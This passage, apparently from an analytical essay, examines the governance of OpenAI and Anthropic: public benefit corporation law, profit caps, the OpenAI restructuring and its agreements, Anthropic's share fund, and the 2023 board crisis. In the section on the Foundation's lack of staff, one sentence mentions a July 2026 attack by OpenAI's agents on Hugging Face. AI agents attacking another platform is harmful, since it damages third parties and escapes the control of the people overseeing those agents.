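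The companies in Murray's study were young and mostly obscure, so a listed company with a legal department would presumably do better. But the laws he studied are stricter than Delaware's because they require a public report. A Delaware PBC need only send its statement to shareholders, so outsiders often can't check whether a private one has complied.

Listed PBCs are easier to monitor, but there are few of them. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that were trading or about to trade in 2026. The best known include Veeva, the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker, all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

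### Permission without a requirement

Michael Dorff, who has written a book on public benefit corporations, calls these statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is more pessimistic, arguing that the statutes at best help companies that already want to behave responsibly. Joo is writing about the model law behind many other states' statutes, but his criticism applies at least as well to Delaware's.

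Companies may not need to be public benefit corporations (PBCs) to pursue a public mission. Warby Parker was donating a pair of glasses for every pair it sold when, according to Dorff and colleagues, it wasn't a PBC.

*A Strong First Step* (2026) replies that boards which take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the good and bad effects of a decision, not only its effect on profit. This is convincing for a fairly narrow class of decisions. Directors of an ordinary company can defend a longer safety test or a refused contract as good for the company's reputation, and Anthropic's directors could probably have defended their stand against the Pentagon that way. The legal permission to weigh other interests against profit starts to matter when a choice is so expensive that directors could not honestly justify it by long-run profit. Taking the $150 bid is one example, and permanently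 shelving a finished model because it is too dangerous might be another. In such cases, PBC directors would be free to do the right thing, while directors of an ordinary company might feel legally bound not to.

Investors will also push hardest in those cases. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite research arguing that directors favour shareholders because investors appoint them and often tie their pay to the share price. The PBC statute changes neither incentive, so the form is most useful to a board that is already determined to resist investors and does very little to make other boards resist.

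OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its operating company accepted a weaker duty to the mission when it became a public benefit corporation (PBC). Campaigners at Not For Private Gain had objected that a PBC's directors would have no primary duty to put the charitable mission first. In an abstract carried by LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA argues that Delaware created the form for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI already had one and used the form to legitimise profit. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have gone beyond the statute. OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule for safety decisions, and Anthropic has given a trust the power to elect most of its directors.

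## Profit limits and the pressure of raising capital

A public benefit corporation can pay its shareholders as much as it earns. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI had a stricter rule of its own design, which capped investors' returns at a high level. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

### How the cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI had only about 100 employees, but it expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing and staff. It therefore announced a new company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees (OpenAI, 2019).

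OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and any further return on that stake would go to the nonprofit. Few investments return 100 times their cost, so this cap would have made no difference to investors in a normally successful start-up. OpenAI justified the high limit by the risk those first investors were taking, and expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

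In practice, OpenAI never had a single profit cap. Microsoft was not in the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different limits. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits". It adds that OpenAI negotiated the figure with each investor. A later rule change was reportedly going to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it about every four years.

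### What the nonprofit gave up

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the profit caps and gave everyone with a stake ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation got 26%, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

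Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let V be the company's eventual value, and let C be the most that all the capped investors and employees could collect in total. Under the cap, the nonprofit would get V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. With ordinary shares, it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74 ≈ 1.35C.

The table assumes that C is $1 trillion.

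| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.312 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure is an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the total. The real terms were also more complex, with different caps for different investors and a separate agreement to share revenue with Microsoft. The higher the total, the better the new deal looks for the nonprofit.

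The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares under certain conditions. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reports that the warrant takes effect if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares are involved, but a person involved in the talks told The Information that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached $5 trillion. Even with an extra $500 billion, the Foundation's total in the table's last row would be only $1.8 trillion, less than half of what it would have had under the cap.

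The new deal is much safer for the nonprofit, though. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI ends up worth $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance that it ends up worth $5 trillion. On average, the nonprofit would get $400 billion under the cap and $247 billion from its shares (ignoring the warrant), but under the cap it would have a 90% chance of getting nothing. The Foundation can also start spending sooner. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and has an interest in presenting the deal favourably, but he is right that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

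The Foundation has so far spent little compared with the value of its stake. It announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and puts its stake at close to $200 billion by September. US law would require a private foundation of that size to pay out about 5% a year, or $10 billion.

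Removing the cap also changed what each party would gain from growth. With C at $1 trillion, investors and employees who had reached their limits would have gained nothing if the company grew from $2 trillion to $5 trillion. With ordinary shares, the holders other than the Foundation gain 74% of that growth, or $2.2 trillion. The cap would therefore have weakened the financial incentive to take risks once OpenAI was already enormously powerful. But because the nonprofit was last in line for the money, it would have profited only from spectacular success, so a board eager for funds would have had a reason to gamble.

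### Arguing over the price

Critics thought the Foundation got far too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the company, and called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. According to Obsolete's summary, he argued partly that control of a company is valuable in itself, and that this alone should have entitled the Foundation to 20% to 40%. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, which weakens this argument. His other argument, that the Foundation gave up a claim on potentially trillions of dollars, is much stronger.

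California had dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. In 1993, Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It did not at first set up a foundation to receive the value, and regulators and consumer groups objected. In 1996 the nonprofit's assets, worth more than $3 billion, went to two new charities, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

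That outcome followed the principle that charity should receive the full value of what the nonprofit had owned. The principle was fairly easy to apply to Blue Cross, because WellPoint already had a stock market price and no earlier investors held capped claims that would be paid before the nonprofit's. OpenAI's nonprofit, however, gave up a claim that would pay off only if the company became one of the most valuable in history, and nobody had ever traded anything like it. Honest experts could easily have disagreed about its value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

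The two deals also divided money and control differently. California's new health charities became grant-makers, while WellPoint operated independently as a business. The OpenAI Foundation must both make grants and oversee the company its endowment depends on. If it forces the company into a long delay for safety reasons, its endowment may lose value.

### Other promises to share the gains

A cap limits what each investor can earn. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose instead that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any truly enormous profits, before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The donation would rise in brackets, like an income tax, and the brackets would depend on the size of the company's annual profit relative to the world economy:

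- nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output
- 20% of profit between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above 10%

In the paper's example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

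Signing such a clause looks cheap when the windfall is unlikely. If a company has a 1% chance of ever owing this amount each year, and it discounts future payments at 10% a year, the promise costs it about $650 million today, only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would accept the clause because its expected cost is low, and courts judge directors by what a promise was likely to cost when the directors made it. They compare the clause to stock options, which can look modest when a company grants them and later make someone a billionaire.

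But this argument gets weaker as AI companies become more successful. With a 50% chance of the same windfall, the promise would cost about $32 billion today, which directors would find much harder to describe as ordinary corporate generosity. No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause.

The paper also discusses whether governments should tax these profits instead, and accepts that this might be better overall. But a willing company can adopt a clause without the political majority that a tax needs, and the clause could send money abroad. The paper also describes the risk that companies would use accounting tricks or contractual loopholes to avoid paying. That seems a serious problem for a promise that might not fall due for decades, when the people who made it will probably have left.

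In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each 50% step builds on the last, a tenfold rise in value would pass five steps and could bring the fund to 15%. These additions are at the board's discretion, so Anthropic has firmly committed only to the initial 5%.

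Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company rather than a charity. Anthropic says that this gives it more flexibility, for example to pay money directly to workers who lose their jobs because of AI. Because the fund is not a charity, it probably also escapes much of the oversight that attorneys general have over charities. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would run the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

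Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values this pledge at $112 billion, based on the price at the company's November stock market listing. The founders would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each, which is still a strong reason to care about the share price. The pledge might even make them care more, because someone who expects to spend billions on curing diseases could easily persuade themselves that faster growth saves lives.

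OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether its share would come from new stock or from existing holders, including the Foundation. If the Foundation supplied the whole stake, the charity would lose almost a fifth of its holding and the other investors would give up nothing.

### Why companies drift away from their missions

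Giving money away does little to make a company behave more safely. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that shareholders can donate to charity just as well as a company can. But they argue that donations don't work as a substitute for changing what the company does when the same activity produces both the profit and the harm. If shareholders worry about mass shootings, it may be better for Walmart to stop selling high-capacity magazines than to pay out the profits for shareholders to spend on gun control. Releasing a dangerous AI model is probably a similar case, because no donation can take the model back from criminals who have used it to shut down a hospital.

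Hart and Zingales also explain how a company can abandon a social aim that most of its owners support, which they call amoral drift. In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. The clean option is better for society, because the polluting one yields only $90 after subtracting the damage. A shareholder will vote for the clean option if she gives harm to others more than five-sixths of the weight she gives to money, since the extra $50 of profit is five-sixths of the $60 of damage.

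Suppose most shareholders feel this way, so the company stays clean and is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that anyone who refuses to sell will be forced out later at $110. Each small shareholder knows that her decision is very unlikely to change the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she gets $120 by selling instead of $110. If it fails, she can buy her shares back for less than she sold them for. Almost everyone therefore sells, and the company starts polluting even though most of its owners would have voted against it.

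Nobody has a similar incentive to turn a dirty company into a clean one. A buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth only $100 once it stopped polluting.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that changes in American law have largely ended this kind of takeover. They think some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price. PBC status should correct that belief. A hostile bidder would also fail at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's trust and founders don't have to sell their votes.

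*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have protected themselves against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but they also gave equity to employees and suppliers whom they cannot easily replace. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they gain from growth, but they can do far more damage by leaving.

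Start-ups pay staff partly in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. This can change what employees want. Someone on a fixed salary mainly needs the company to survive, while someone with a large shareholding may prefer a risky plan that could make them rich. In early 2024, OpenAI's employees were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A few months before the sale, most of them had threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired.

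The chapter presents its account of that revolt as speculative. Many employees may simply have liked Altman or thought the board had handled the matter badly. But a board would have faced the same threat whatever the employees' motives were.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

A hypothetical computing supplier owns 15% of an AI developer and makes $30 of profit on every $100 of computing it sells. The developer buys $10 billion of computing from the supplier, and the computing turns out to be useless. As a shareholder, the supplier bears 15% of that loss, or $1.5 billion, but it made $3 billion on the sale. It gains $1.5 billion overall, while the other shareholders lose money. Such a supplier has good reason to favour more computing than even a purely profit-seeking investor would want, and to dislike any pause in training.

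Both leading mission-driven developers have investors in roughly this position. When Microsoft received its 27% of OpenAI, OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, Transformer reports. Microsoft also reportedly receives about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI. Anthropic has committed to spending more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud services, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also sells Claude to its own customers, and estimates made before the listing put its stake in Anthropic at about 15% to 19%. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on that stake in the first quarter of 2026.

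Anthropic's listing tied it even more closely to its suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock and Broadcom about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Broadcom already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and had offered to finance some of the payments.

These companies don't all want the same thing, though. Google competes with Anthropic, so it might be happy to see a rival slow down. A supplier that is owed money also wants its customer to stay solvent, so it has a reason to discourage reckless bets. And a financial interest in growth doesn't prove that a supplier has ever pressed a developer to take a safety risk. But if one did, the developer would find it hard to refuse. According to the *Amoral Drift* chapter, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

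### Whether the frontier requires this kind of money

The companies reply that they can't stay at the frontier without more money than any charity could raise. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it. That would cover roughly three years of computing at its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending, and much less if spending keeps growing as fast as it has.

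OpenAI has a good argument for raising capital, but it doesn't establish that investors need unlimited returns. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance structure. Zingales, one of the economists behind the theory of amoral drift, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds. Altman gave a different reason for abolishing the cap. He said it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete points out that this is a strange reason, because the cap matters only if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable.

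The fund-raising record fits both views. OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars while the caps were in force, but some of that money came with conditions. The company would have faced demands to repay $26.6 billion if investors had not accepted the restructuring, and SoftBank approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment as the restructuring went through. Investors were evidently willing to fund a capped company, at least if they expected the cap to be removed.

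Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will give up control more readily than profit. The company offered the public only one of its five classes of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), yet it priced the shares above the range it had first proposed (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

Some ways of raising money may create less pressure. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. However, someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from the mission could choose easy targets. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, which may be long before any harm appears.

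The chapter also considers unusual kinds of debt, such as bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons its mission. Either would make drifting from the mission expensive for existing shareholders, and the cash would let the company pay staff and suppliers without giving them equity. The main obstacle is finding enough lenders who care about the mission. The chapter notes that private start-ups cannot raise money from ordinary savers, many of whom might care. Anthropic now can, but it is unclear whether the public would lend it tens of billions of dollars on such terms.

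A single company that limits its investors' returns must always compete for money with companies that don't. Hart and Zingales describe a similar dilemma for a company with one dirty rival. If the company stays clean, it may lose the whole market to the rival, which then does the damage anyway. A tax or profit limit that applied to every frontier developer would largely avoid this problem, because investors could no longer escape it by backing a competitor.

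## Control by a nonprofit board: OpenAI

OpenAI gave up its profit cap in 2025 but kept a nonprofit in control of the business. The nonprofit exercises that control mostly through its board's power to decide who leads the company. In November 2023 the board used this power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but agreed within five days to reinstate him.

### From research lab to parent company

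OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products. It relied on donations, including $137 million in cash (less than a third of it from Elon Musk, one of the founders) and free or discounted computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to OpenAI's history of its structure (OpenAI, 2024), by 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. That year it created a capped-profit subsidiary, which raised more than $100 million at first and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

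The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary directly. Investors had a right to capped profits but no vote on who sat on the board, and the directors chose their own successors. A chief executive who lost the board's support therefore could not appeal to large shareholders to vote the directors out, as is possible in an ordinary company. The directors' legal duty was to the mission, and the independent directors held no shares in the company.

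By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive.

### Five days in November 2023

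On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day, as did three others, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

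Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. By Sunday night the talks had failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

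On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new board then declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his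 board seat.

The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI has published only a summary of the report. But the summary also supports the old board in part, because WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. This means the old directors really had concluded that Altman wasn't candid with them.

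### Why a valid legal power failed

The board's right to dismiss Altman gave it power only over his job. Much of OpenAI's value lay in the expertise of a few hundred employees, who were free to resign. Start-up employees who threaten to leave together would normally struggle to find an employer with enough money and chips to hire them all. Microsoft had both, as well as a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.

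The directors could have held out. The staff letter accused them of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That position has some logic, because a charity exists to serve its purpose and may decide that closing a business serves it best. But Microsoft's offer made closure pointless. The staff would have continued the same research inside an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it, and the board would have controlled a company without employees.

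Employees also had money at stake, because the company was planning a sale of their shares. But the way the directors dismissed Altman made it easy for people with no financial motive to oppose them. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry and had not warned key stakeholders, completed an inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. The directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

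The directors had evidence they did not make public, and some of it came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman had displayed a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, according to Newsday. Murati said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

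Altman called himself honest and trustworthy and blamed the conflict on misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the court, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His critics had their own interests, since Toner had lost her board seat and Sutskever and Murati have both founded rival AI companies. But Sutskever also had a strong financial reason not to damage OpenAI. ABC7 News reported that he estimated his remaining stake in the company at about $7 billion.

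WilmerHale's finding that the directors had no particular safety problem in mind may be true, but the testimony makes it less reassuring. Part-time directors learn about safety mainly from the chief executive and people who report to him, so if they can't believe him about ordinary business, they can't rely on what he tells them about dangerous models either.

The board might have prevented Altman's return if it had shown senior staff the evidence, agreed on a successor they trusted and talked to Microsoft before dismissing him. This might not have been enough, because anyone it consulted could have warned Altman, and Microsoft could still have hired everyone.

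### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI’s operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff to run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI argued that investors providing this much capital "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. It also complained that the nonprofit could not easily do anything except control the company, and promised that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced charities in history. These arguments have some merit, because a charity with tens of billions of dollars can do a lot of good, and the events of 2023 had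 shown that the nonprofit's control was weaker than it looked.

Opponents of OpenAI's plan to make its nonprofit a minority shareholder included former OpenAI employees and a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI. Not For Private Gain, whose contributors include lawyers from the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. Its main legal argument was that attorneys general, who supervise charities, could hold the whole business to its mission as long as a charity ran it. Under the plan, only shareholders could have sued the company for grossly neglecting that mission.

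On 5 May 2025, OpenAI backed down and announced that the nonprofit would keep control (OpenAI, 2025). It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal.

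OpenAI may also have kept the nonprofit in charge to resist outside control. In February 2025, while Musk was trying to take over the company, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to help fend him off. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites this report to argue that, if the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their control mostly protects them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

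*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies have different legal structures but all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests. The need for capital drove OpenAI's changes in 2019 and 2025, but its decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control is a partial exception. OpenAI had wanted to end that control for financial reasons, and most likely backed down because two officials with the power to sue were unwilling to allow the change.

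### What the restructuring agreements require

OpenAI settled the details in October 2025 in the restructuring agreements. These consist of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and a statement of no objection from Delaware with very similar terms.

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, or create almost any other shares that carry a vote on directors. Other people own 74% of the company's stock, a figure Fortune confused with control when it wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control".

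The other shareholders' one power over the board is to help remove directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. This makes a shareholder revolt difficult, but a director who expects one may still be more careful about upsetting investors.

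For most decisions, the directors have the ordinary PBC duty to balance profit against other interests. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, and the agreements specifically rule out shareholders' financial interests. If a three-month safety delay would cost the company $2 billion, the directors can't count the shareholders' loss as a reason to release the model sooner.

Directors might still consider money indirectly. OpenAI's Charter says that the company must stay at the cutting edge to serve its mission, so a director could argue that losing $2 billion would let a less careful rival take the lead. The mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, wouldn't rule this out. OpenAI changed the mission's wording six times over nine years of tax filings and dropped the last reference to safety in the 2025 form, according to Fortune. The Charter does discuss safety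 at some length, and the agreements require the company to publish it as the principles for carrying out the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer. A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The full extent of its authority depends on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, and nobody outside knows how broadly the company interprets "safety and security". For example, Not For Private Gain criticises the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

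The table compares the three arrangements, largely following Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's leaders | The nonprofit | Shareholders | The Foundation appoints the directors; it or two-thirds of shareholders can remove them |
| Priority when profit and mission conflict | The mission | A balance | The mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
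| Who governs AGI once OpenAI builds it | The nonprofit | No special rule | No special rule, beyond the Foundation's other powers |
| What attorneys general can oversee | The whole business, through the nonprofit | The nonprofit only | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the agreements' terms |

The agreements also contain several duties to report and explain:

- The company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission.
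- Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its Class N rights.

The notice period gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but not a veto. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board give up its Class N shares. It doesn't list this among the steps that require notice, although giving them up would presumably count as a change of control.

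San Francisco's Superior Court hears disputes under the California agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing. The agreement makes OpenAI answerable to a court, which its Charter never did. The public isn't a party to it, so citizens who think OpenAI has broken its commitments will probably have to persuade the attorney general to act. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents the concessions as ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", but no agreement of this kind can ensure that by itself.

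These terms protect the Foundation against investors or managers who might try to take away its powers by legal means. In 2023 the board kept all its legal powers but still had to back down because the staff could leave, and the agreements do not reduce that threat.

### The first year

Most outside assessments of OpenAI's first year under the agreements come from critics' campaigns. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and judged OpenAI compliant on five. It rated eight more "presumed compliant", usually because no public evidence suggested otherwise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that appeared around the first anniversary, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the same arrangements as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry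 today".

#### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. Directors who sit on both boards at least know the business well, and the 2023 board might have handled the crisis better if it had been closer to the staff.

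But most of the Foundation's directors are in the awkward position of supervising themselves. By late 2026, nine of the 11 also served on the company's board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, removing the company's directors would take six votes, at least four of them from people who sit on the company's board. These nine also owe different duties in each role. As directors of the company, they may have to weigh investors' interests in a big contract, while as directors of the charity, they must judge whether the company is neglecting its mission. To address this, the agreements provide for annual training on these duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

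The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Christiano also joined the SSC, and he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

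*OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move, because OpenAI made it during an uproar over its safety practices. Even if it was, Christiano is well qualified to question the company's safety claims, and Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise. But California's memorandum says a "current" director would end up serving only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said one would "transition" to that role. OpenAI instead added a new person, so everyone who already sat on both boards stayed on both. The Delaware terms require only that two directors stay off the company's board, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met this requirement.

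The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to feature on OpenAI's website. Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, which came about two months after the agreements. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares at the time. None of this proves that anyone acted improperly, and experienced technology executives often have such ties. But the agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, and the company's own board decides which directors meet that requirement.

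#### A committee without its own staff

As of early September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors who are supposed to check the safety work of a company with thousands of employees, and incidents as complicated as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

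Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial suggests that this was a choice. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, and it would be wasteful for the Foundation to build a second research lab. Overseeing the company's safety work is a much smaller job, but it still requires people with time to read the test results.

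The memorandum obliges the company to provide, free of charge, whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the legal position when it says that the memorandum obliges the Foundation itself to staff the committee properly. The Foundation could get help by asking the company for it, but employees on loan might hesitate to criticise managers they will later work for again, so independent staff would be better.

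#### The annual report

The company's first public report on its mission seems to have been due in late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but none appears to have come out by late November. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" without setting a date, so OpenAI may argue that it still has time. This promise was one of the more useful concessions for outsiders because Delaware's PBC law requires no public report.

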